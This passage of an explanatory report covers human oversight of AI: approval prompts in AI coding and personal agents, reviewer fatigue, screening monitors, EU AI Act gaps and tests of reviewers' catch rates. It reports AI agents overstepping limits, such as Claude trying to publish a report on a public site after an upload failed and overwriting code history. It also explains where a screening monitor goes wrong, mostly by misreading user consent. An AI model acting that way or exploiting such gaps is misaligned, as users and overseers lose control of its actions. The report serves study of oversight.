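Careful human review protects readers much better than a label does, which supports exempting reviewed text from labelling. When the review is rushed, readers get less protection and also lose the label. The Act does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so excluding rushed reviews from the exemption depends on how the Commission describes proper review. The final Code does not require publishers to keep records that would show which reviews were rushed.

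A publisher can both review and label its text, but labels have drawbacks too. Readers may also distrust the 80 articles that were correct from the start, and some would ignore sound advice about vaccination. Publishers also worry about losing readers. Search Engine Journal's *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions*, written for people who run websites, presents human review as one of several exceptions that may exempt them from labelling.

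The AI Office tested designs for an EU label with users in several member states. According to the European Commission's Code, people noticed all of the designs, but those that added a word such as "modified" to the letters "AI" were significantly clearer and more noticeable. The Code therefore offers one icon for fully generated content and another for modified content. The tests also covered trust and perceived authenticity, but the published summary gives no figure for *p*, which measures how many people act differently after seeing a label.

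## AI agents that ask before they act

A radiologist or a health editor reviews one finished item at a time. An AI agent, software that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal, may read a file, run a command, search a website and send an email within a minute. Developers have therefore built the checkpoint into the agent's work, so it pauses and asks its user before certain actions.

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. Dots are personal agents that OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026. They work in the background on their own cloud computer and can use more than 4,000 apps, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*.

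### Which actions trigger a prompt

In both products, a setting determines what the agent may do without approval. The table shows the main settings from Anthropic's *Permission modes* and OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. The ChatGPT settings also control how Dots use connected apps.

| Product | Setting | What the agent does without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Manual | Reads project files and runs read-only commands |
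| Claude Code | Accept edits | Also edits, moves and deletes files in the project |
| Claude Code | Auto | Most things, while a second AI model checks the riskier actions and blocks some |
| Claude Code | Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no check |
| ChatGPT apps | Always ask | Nothing in the connected app |
| ChatGPT apps | Allow read actions | Reads information |
| ChatGPT apps | Allow low-risk actions | Also makes changes that count as low-risk |
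| ChatGPT apps | Allow all actions | Everything the app supports |

OpenAI treats an action as riskier if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. Examples include sending an email, deleting a record, changing who can see a file and buying something. Dots come with built-in rules for when to ask, and users can add their own. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot noticed that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. It prepared the invoice and sent it after the tester approved.

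Manual used to be the normal starting mode in Claude Code. Since August 2026, Anthropic has been making auto mode the default.

### What a standing permission covers

Before a riskier action, ChatGPT shows a card with the app and the proposed action. The user can refuse, allow the action once, or allow it along with future low-risk actions on the same account. Some cards also have an "Always allow" button, but OpenAI does not offer it to members of employer-managed workspaces or for actions that need extra safety review.

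Purchases have a stricter check. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet for some US subscribers in November 2026. Users can review the items and the total cost (Financial Express, *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*). They then confirm each purchase with a face or fingerprint scan (Engadget, *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*, 2026).

A standing permission can cover far more than the user has in mind. A Claude Code user who is tired of approving the same test command can write a narrow rule that always allows it. A rule that allows every command starting with "python" amounts to general permission, because a Python program can do almost anything on the computer. Claude Code's auto mode sets such broad rules aside.

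Auto mode also interprets the user's messages. To clear a blocked action, the user must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as which branch of the code the agent may overwrite. This approval normally covers one action. A user can also set a limit, such as telling the agent to wait for a review before it deploys anything. But that limit exists only as a message, so it can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. To guarantee that the limit lasts, the user needs a separate rule that blocks the action in every mode.

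Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* advises private users to be similarly precise. It suggests telling a Dot that a budget is a spending limit and does not authorise a purchase, and that approval for one message does not cover the next.

### How often people say yes

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. Like the low override rate in Poland's job offices, these high approval rates don't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless.

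To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The screening model behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

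The testers worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so programmers protecting their own project may check more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because customers get more work out of an agent that pauses less. OpenAI has the same incentive. Users criticised the first Dots settings for constantly asking permission, and the company plans to adjust them, as one of its product leads said in Chaco Prensa's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026).

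People reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it changes anything, a much higher rate than for individual commands. A plan is easier to judge than one command in a long series because it arrives once and describes the whole task. But users may reject a plan because they want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes.

An Anthropic study of millions of interactions found that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to Blockchain News. Interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of turns. Some of this may only reflect people changing a default they disliked,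 according to the study's text as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

Experienced users thus seem to monitor agents instead of approving each action. The figures don't show whether their interruptions stop dangerous actions or only annoying ones.

Standing permissions have also spread. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands. Most of these rules were broad, such as "python". A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts bypassed.

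### Does approving wear people out?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use earlier research on automation to explain these habits. A person using an agent has to do their own work while also judging each step the agent takes. The agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. Once the decisions feel routine, people make them by habit and do not easily switch back to careful thought mid-task. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

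The paper extends Bainbridge's 1983 point about skills lost through lack of practice to AI agents, and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". If a developer trains an agent on user approvals as a sign of success, there may also be a feedback loop in which tired users reward plans that are easy to approve without much scrutiny.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, whereas an agent needs the user to authorise an action, often as part of a plan that is already running. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

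The argument about fatigue within a session fits Anthropic's figures well. The long-term claim is less certain because it rests partly on self-reports and on studies of other tasks, such as essay writing, and because the colonoscopy studies had conflicting results on whether doctors lose skill.

### Two hundred prompts a day

Suppose a programmer gets 200 prompts a day and spends 10 seconds on each. That takes 33 minutes a day, or 11 hours in a month of 20 working days, not counting the time to refocus after each interruption. Suppose also that one prompt in 200 is for a dangerous action, which makes 20 a month. If the programmer catches 17% of those among the first 50 prompts of the day and 5% of those among the other 150, they catch 8% overall.

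If the agent asks only before irreversible or costly actions, the programmer is left with 10 prompts a day and spends two minutes on each. These 200 prompts a month include 16 of the 20 dangerous actions.

| | Approve everything | Approve only irreversible or costly actions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts a day | 200 | 10 |
| Time per prompt | 10 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Time a day | 33 minutes | 20 minutes |
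| Dangerous actions the programmer sees in a month | 20 | 16 |
| Dangerous actions caught at the testers' rates | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Dangerous actions caught if longer review stops half | – | 8 |

The selective design does better as long as the programmer catches more than 10% of the dangerous actions it shows. Like the Swedish risk score, it reserves human review for the riskiest cases, but here nobody sees the four dangerous actions that the rule leaves out. Rules like this also miss harm that builds up from many steps that each do little damage.

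Wrongly refusing an AI agent's safe command matters less than wrongly overturning a correct diagnosis, because the agent usually finds another way or asks again. The user can therefore reasonably refuse when in doubt.

### Limits, stop buttons, undo and a second model

Limits agreed in advance prevent an agent from taking some actions. OpenAI plans to let Wallet users set spending limits and approve particular products beforehand, according to Financial Express. Spending limits apply consistently without the user's attention, but they don't account for the details of each purchase. A €100 limit would block a more expensive mistake but still allow a €90 purchase of the wrong item.

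Monitoring with a stop control is already possible, because users can open a Dot's cloud computer at any time to see what it is doing. OpenAI advises users of its ChatGPT agent to stop a task immediately if something seems suspicious. This suits a programmer who is watching the screen much better than someone using a background agent, since people use one so they can do something else. The agent could send an alert, but it would have to come in time, and an early version of Dots warned the OpenAI product lead of a meeting only three minutes before it began.

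An undo period allows the action and gives the user time to reverse it. Claude Code's setting for accepting edits works roughly like this, because the agent changes the files and the programmer reviews the changes afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues favour reviewing such related changes as a batch, which makes them easier to judge than one at a time. A mail program could hold an agent's messages for ten minutes before sending them. Undo fails when information leaves the organisation. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Taking the page down later would not have removed any copies people had already made.

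Auto mode blocked that attempt. It uses a separate AI model to screen riskier actions before they run. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When the model blocks an action, Claude Code usually looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

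Anthropic tested an earlier version on its own employees' work. The model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, it would wrongly block less than one of the programmer's 200 actions a day. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the code's history.

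In the experiment with the testers, people caught only six dangerous commands that the screening model had let through. Adding a reviewer who approves requests out of habit after the screening model would have raised the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems, and describes auto mode as arguably a step back for someone who checks every action carefully.

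A comparison of real sessions also favours the screening model. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### The case for deciding beforehand

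*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops a general theory of oversight based on limits agreed in advance. Before the agent starts, the person responsible writes down its rules, constraints and values, and when it must stop and ask. The agent works within this framework. Afterwards, the person reviews its actions and the reasons it recorded, and revises the framework for next time.

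One example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. It drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests. If she had to approve every reply, the agent would save her little time. A weekly summary would take less of her time but might not reveal that the agent had brushed off an important collaborator.

One argument for anticipatory oversight is that it gives people the work they do best. Research on automated control divides a supervisor's job into planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring is what people do worst over time, because their attention drifts and anomalies start to look familiar. Anticipatory oversight shifts their effort from monitoring to planning beforehand and learning from the result afterward.

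It also makes people spell out what they want. According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, OpenAI's chief executive compared delegating to a Dot with delegating to a chief of staff. But a chief of staff has absorbed years of unwritten expectations, and a manager can ask whether they understand why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that people can't rely on either of these with an agent, so they have to put the broader reasons in writing. Otherwise an agent may follow each instruction and still fail to serve its purpose, like a self-driving car that brakes and merges correctly but ignores its owner's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly.

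Mitchell and colleagues object that nobody can list every sequence of actions, or every failure, of an agent built to be flexible, and conclude that someone has to supervise it while it runs. A second objection is that many Claude Code users did write rules in advance, and those rules mostly gave the agent more freedom than it needed. Inspection afterwards also depends on a person reading logs, which is as tedious as reading prompts.

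Baum and colleagues themselves discuss the risk of an illusion of control. Someone who has written ten rules can feel in control of a thousand actions that the rules don't mention. Under their account, that person is also answerable for the result, whether or not they were at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. This is reasonable for a company that can test an agent and refine its rules, but harsh on a private customer who has no good way to find out how the agent will interpret them.

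Under this approach, the agent asks for approval only in the conditions the framework names, so its success depends on choosing those conditions well. Most private users will probably keep the maker's defaults.

### Where the AI Act leaves a gap

The AI Act gives the makers of personal agents broad freedom in setting approval defaults. Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and Annex III does not list managing email, booking travel or shopping as high-risk uses. OpenAI could remove every approval prompt from Dots without breaching Article 14, but it would still have to ensure that people who get messages from a Dot learn that they are dealing with AI.

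Private users have no oversight duties either, because Article 3(4) defines "deployer" to exclude anyone who uses a system for a personal, non-professional activity. The table compares four users of an agent.

| Who uses the agent, and for what | Must its maker design it for human oversight? | Must the user oversee it? |
|---|---|---|
| A private person, to book a holiday | No | No, because the person is not a deployer |
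| A freelancer, to send invoices | No | No, because the system is not high-risk |
| An employer, with an agent sold for screening applicants | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Yes, from the same date |
| An employer, with a general agent that it sets to rank applicants | Not the original maker, if it ruled out such uses | Yes, and the employer may also take on the provider's duties |

The last row follows from Article 25, which treats a company as a system's provider if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. An employer that did this would have to meet Article 14 with a product whose prompts someone else designed.

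The rule in the Commission's draft guidelines against splitting a system into modules also covers agents. According to Mondaq's summary, agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose count as one system. If one agent collects CVs, a second compares them and a third sends invitations, the three form a high-risk recruitment system, even if a person approves the third agent's emails.

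The usual approval prompts would also be a poor way to oversee such a system. They appear when an agent is about to do something, such as send five invitations. The other 195 applicants are rejected when the second agent ranks them too low, but no prompt appears because nothing leaves the system at that point. The recruiter sees five sensible emails and clicks "Allow". To review the rejections, the employer would need a checkpoint on the ranking, before the third agent writes to anyone.

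## Proposals for testing whether oversight works

An employer that has a person review an AI system's ranking of job applicants still needs to find out whether the reviewer catches errors. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, but it sets no minimum catch rate, no maximum rate of wrongful overrides and no method for measuring either. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed ways to fill this gap. The least demanding is a checklist, and the most demanding would require an organisation to prove that its reviewers are effective before it may rely on them.

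### What a checklist can establish

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes how an auditor might use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been told about the tendency to overtrust AI, that the overseer has had adequate training in what the system can and cannot do, and that there is a stop button.

Software could do some of this checking. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a proposed AI tool for finding gaps in a company's compliance with the Act, has a similar list for human oversight. It flags a system if oversight measures are missing or incomplete, or if no interface lets the responsible people understand the system and step in. It also checks separately whether they can disregard, override and reverse an output quickly enough to matter.

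Checks like these are cheap, apply in the same way to every company and find real failures. An auditor can tell without an experiment that a checkpoint is useless if the reviewer's screen has no way to reject an output. But an auditor using such a list in the Polish job offices would have found a working override function without learning how rarely the clerks used it.

Langer and colleagues add that nobody can complete the list, since its items can go into any amount of detail, from the skills a reviewer needs to the longest shift they should work. Without a testable standard, almost any arrangement can pass, because a company can always explain afterwards why its own was the best possible.

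Documents have a similar weakness. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties and oversight, points out that Article 14 requires an ability to override, which a regulator can verify no better than a client can. According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a log can satisfy the letter of the Act's recording duty and still be useless as evidence of oversight. Suppose a log records only an output, a time and the reviewer's staff number. It proves that someone clicked at that time. Unless it also records which documents the reviewer had open and whether they could see the reasons for a score, nobody can tell whether they could have noticed a mistake.

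### The planned European standard

Many providers will probably rely on harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the articles it covers. The first such standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, is about quality management (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026), so it does not settle what effective oversight is.

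The standard on human oversight is further behind. The standards bodies planned a single document, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and AESIA still cited it under that title in December 2025. They have since split it into three parts and moved human oversight to prEN 18229-3. By July 2026, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed prEN 18229-1 as covering logging alone. Germany's standards institute, DIN, released the draft of prEN 18229-3 on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

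DIN sells the draft from €105.20, but the table of contents is free. It lists retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring as the three categories of oversight measure. It does not list approval before an output takes effect, which fits Baum and Laux's view of oversight as a role outside the chain of decisions. The exception is remote biometric identification, which has a section titled "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". Another section covers the reviewers' independence and could settle what the Act means by requiring two people to confirm a match "separately".

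Two clauses cover automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. Both start on page 21, as does the next clause, so the testing clause is less than a page long. That leaves little room for a detailed protocol. Unless the final version is longer, providers will probably have to decide how many errors to plant and what share of them reviewers must catch.

The standard also has a limited audience, primarily organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing of the same draft. But an employer or benefits office that only uses a system decides how many files a reviewer must clear in a day, which may affect the catch rate more than anything the provider builds.

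In October 2025, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) explained an exceptional procedure that lets them skip the final vote on an AI standard if the public enquiry goes well. They would then address comments from the enquiry, including any criticism of the testing clause, only in the next version. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) is a sign of wider unease about the process. Whoever writes the testing clause will largely determine how much proof of oversight the Act requires in practice.

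### Awareness of automation bias and its reduction

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 is apparently the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They mainly criticize it for not requiring anyone to reduce that bias. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on AI, and many could treat this as a duty to print a warning in the manual.

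Such warnings may not work. In the European experiment on hiring and lending, professionals who learned that their software could lead them to discriminate followed it about as often as those with a fair model. Awareness also does not address the other causes of automation bias, such as tiredness, a heavy workload or a confusing screen. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that providers should have to take measures that make over-reliance less likely, since Article 14(1) sets effectiveness as the standard.

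They also find that the Act places the duty on the wrong party, the provider, or at least on only one of the two parties that should have it. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, training and working conditions. Article 26, which covers deployers' obligations, doesn't mention automation bias. They think courts could read a matching duty into the deployer's obligation to assign competent and well-supported people to oversight.

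A court would still struggle to establish that automation bias had occurred. One wrong approval does not prove it, because people also make mistakes for other reasons. Re-enacting the process as an experiment would usually cost too much. For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look for signs of inattention in the time stamps.

In some cases nobody knows what the right decision was. Suppose a provider defines its hiring tool as fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the employer interviews three women and four men. The ratio is 75%, so the result is unfair by the provider's definition. The employer may still consider the process fair, and European discrimination law has relied less on such ratios than on context. Nobody can then say whether a recruiter who accepted the tool's list relied on it too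 much or agreed with it for good reasons.

Measures against over-reliance can also go too far. A provider that taught reviewers to distrust the system would raise both the catch rate and the wrongful-override rate. The Act names over-reliance as the cause of missed errors but doesn't name any causes of needless corrections. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this may reflect a choice to tolerate human mistakes as long as people still make the decisions. But these mistakes can harm people, for example when an official overturns a correct output and someone loses a benefit.

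### Counting the errors that reviewers catch

The alternative is to measure how well the reviewers perform. Langer and colleagues describe studies in which people oversee a system for a set time while researchers record whether the participants notice wrong outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly.

A test also needs a definition of success. *Keeping an Eye on AI* calls oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, and describes three increasingly demanding ways of achieving this. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails. In error detection, the person finds and overrides wrong outputs. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either alone.

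Neither paper prescribes a sample size, so the example below uses invented figures. A city uses AI to recommend whether to grant or refuse housing benefit, and caseworkers make the final decision. Housing benefit suits a test because legal rules determine the correct decision in most cases.

1. The city draws 200 closed files at random. Two experienced officials decide each one without seeing the AI's recommendation, and a third settles disagreements. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, the files contain about 20 wrong recommendations.
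2. The city divides the files into four blocks of 50, each with five wrong recommendations.
3. Twenty caseworkers each decide one block with the AI's recommendation and a different block without it, at their usual pace. Half of them start with the AI.
4. The city compares all the decisions with the officials' answers.

If each block comes up five times with the AI and five times without, the city gets 1,000 decisions of each kind. Of those with the AI, 100 concern a wrong recommendation and 900 a right one. Suppose the caseworkers correct 60 of the 100 and wrongly overturn 36 of the 900:

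| Who decides | Wrong decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The AI alone | 100 |
| Caseworkers alone | 130 |
| Caseworkers who see the AI's recommendation | 76 (40 missed errors and 36 new ones) |

The combination outperforms both the AI and the caseworkers, which is called synergy, but chance could account for part of the gain. The combination makes 24 fewer errors than the AI alone, with a margin of error of about 15 if every decision is independent. But five people decide each file, and a file that misleads one of them will often mislead others. If their answers have a correlation of 0.2, the margin grows to about 20. The city could still conclude that review helps, but not how much it helps.

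A much smaller test would show very little. If reviewers caught 60% of only 20 wrong recommendations, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 81%.

The test takes 500 hours of caseworkers' time at 15 minutes a decision, and the two officials need another 200 hours if they spend half an hour on each file. That is about four months of work for one full-time employee, which a small company often can't spare, though a city can. Langer and colleagues raise the same concern. They add that organisations would need people trained in running such studies, that results from one setting may not hold in another, and that it is unclear whether to repeat a test after every software update or change of staff.

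Oversight is harder to test when the system is accurate. If the AI were wrong in 1% of cases, the city would have to check 2,000 files to find 20 errors, which would take the two officials 2,000 hours. Planting errors is the practical solution, but the errors have to be rare and resemble the system's real mistakes. Reviewers who see a wrong recommendation in every tenth file may become more suspicious than they would be in normal work. However, a test in which errors are as rare as in reality needs far more decisions.

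Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. That could miss the worst cases, because every box can be ticked, giving a clear result, even when the reviewer has stopped reading. It would be better to run the experiment when the logs show warning signs, such as approvals within seconds or an override rate far below that of a similar office.

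If reviewers do badly, the framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* can help to find out whether they lacked the right information, failed to notice it, misinterpreted it or could not act on what they found. The Dutch officials who received a risk score without reasons lacked the information, and more training in automation bias would not have supplied it.

### People, AI and both together

The broadest evidence on whether people and AI do better together is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers more than a hundred peer-reviewed studies. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, combinations of humans and AI performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The combinations lost performance in decision-making tasks and gained in tasks where people created something. They also lost performance when the AI was better than the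 people, and gained when it was not.

Human review checkpoints tend to fall on the unfavourable side of both comparisons, because reviewers make decisions and organisations have most reason to adopt AI where it performs well. The second result is also consistent with the error formula, under which a more accurate system needs a more discerning reviewer.

The meta-analysis sets a high bar, however, because it compares people working with AI against whichever does better alone. Suppose the city's caseworkers had caught only 40% of the wrong recommendations and overturned 5% of the right ones. They would have made 105 wrong decisions, more than the AI alone but far fewer than the 130 they make without it. That is a loss by Vaccaro and colleagues' standard, but for a city that is not allowed to let software decide alone, it is an improvement on the only lawful alternative, which is caseworkers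 deciding without the AI.

An average across a hundred studies also can't predict how well a particular arrangement will work. People and AI worked well together in the Swedish screening trial and on the Danish job portal, while Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through.

Some figures on automation bias sound worse than they are. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of the errors that remained, so it does not show whether the AI helped overall. If assistance had cut errors from 100 to 60, about 27 of the 60 would have come from automation bias, but patients would still have been better off.

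### Proof before use

In a 2022 article on government algorithms, Ben Green argued that rules requiring human oversight rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In his view, such rules fail to help and also do harm, because they let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". Green would require an agency to show that oversight works before relying on it.

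Under this proposal, the city would have to run the housing test before launch and publish the result. If the caseworkers caught too few errors, the city could no longer cite their review as the reason an unreliable system was safe. It would have to improve the system, change the review or do without the AI. The Act's impact assessment requires neither evidence that oversight works nor approval.

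Poland's experience supports Green. Job offices profiled the unemployed for five years, but nobody tested whether the clerks corrected the scheme's mistakes before it ended. The ministry could have found out by running a test at a few offices in the first months.

One objection is that waiting for test results can also do harm. In the example, caseworkers make 130 mistakes in 1,000 decisions without AI and would make 76 with it. If the city handles 1,000 claims a month, a six-month delay would lead to more than 300 avoidable wrong decisions. But this is a stronger reason to test quickly than not to test, since the city can't know whether the AI will reduce mistakes until it has a result.

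A more serious problem is that a test before launch measures reviewers at their most attentive, when they are new to the system, have no reason to trust it yet and know it is being tested. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and trust that builds over months could have a similar effect. An agency that passed once could rely for years on a catch rate its staff no longer reach. Green's rule would need to require a new test every year or after any major change to the system.

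### Blame without control

Organisations can advertise human reviewers without testing them. Wilson, Swana and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. A company says that there is a "human in the loop", which sounds safe, but doesn't explain what the human does. The phrase "human in the loop" comes from systems such as remotely operated machines, where information flows to a person and instructions flow back. A refused loan has no such return path. Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the person has on the decisions and whether anyone has shown it.

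Companies sometimes have a legal incentive to claim human involvement. The earlier cases showed that a company can escape some GDPR duties if a person takes part in the decision. The proposed AI Liability Directive, meant to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, would have added another incentive because it excluded systems in which a human played a role. The Commission withdrew it in February 2025.

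This may harm the reviewers too. In 2019 the researcher M. C. Elish described the "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that deforms in a crash to absorb force that would otherwise reach the passengers. Similarly, the person closest to an automated system can take blame that would otherwise fall on its designers or the organisation that uses it, despite having had little control over what happened.

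Suppose one of the city's caseworkers has to clear 200 files a day and approves a wrongful refusal that leaves a family homeless. The log shows the caseworker's name and the time, the training certificate shows that the caseworker knew about automation bias, and the software had an override button. The documents that prove the city's compliance now make the caseworker look at fault. If the city had tested reviewers at 200 files a day and found that they caught 10% of errors, the same refusal would look like the predictable result of a workload the city chose. Testing may therefore be reviewers' best protection, even though it can feel like a threat to them.

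### Reasons for oversight other than accuracy

Some defenders of human oversight would keep a reviewer even if tests showed no fall in errors. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives two reasons for oversight besides reducing bias and error. The first is accountability. An AI system is not a legal person and can't be liable for harm, so somebody must be answerable for what it does. The second is empathy. In one example, a teacher notices that a student keeps doing badly, talks to the student and learns about a learning disability, undiagnosed mental health problems or siblings who need care. The teacher can then extend a deadline or arrange support, which a system that applies the same standard to everyone would not do.

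A related argument is that dignity requires letting someone who may lose their home or job put their case to a person who can understand it and is accountable for the decision. On this view, being heard matters even to people who lose their case, and a more accurate machine can't replace it.

These arguments explain why people want a human involved, but they aren't enough to satisfy Article 14, which requires oversight to aim at reducing risks. Corrêa and colleagues note that the Act, unlike much of the academic literature, does not present human autonomy as a purpose of oversight.

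Human review checkpoints can also add mistakes, and a test would show how many. A city might reasonably accept five more mistakes per 1,000 decisions so that a person is accountable for each decision. With a very accurate system, the same reviewers could add dozens. The people affected by those mistakes also have a claim to fair treatment, and it is hard to see how a process that wrongs them respects their dignity.

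There is often a cheaper way to get the same benefits. A person who wants to be heard needs to talk to someone who can change the decision, and this doesn't require a reviewer for every file. The city could accept the AI's favourable recommendations without review and have a caseworker speak to each applicant the AI proposes to refuse, where empathy can be of use.

Accountability and dignity don't depend on a catch rate, so they need separate tests. For accountability, the city would have to show that its reviewers had the time, information and authority to decide otherwise, and that the city bears the consequences when the process fails. For dignity, it could count how many people spoke to a reviewer before a decision against them, and how often what they said changed the result. Uber's reviewers in Kraków would have failed the dignity test even if all their fraud findings had been correct,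 because nobody from the company had spoken to the drivers.
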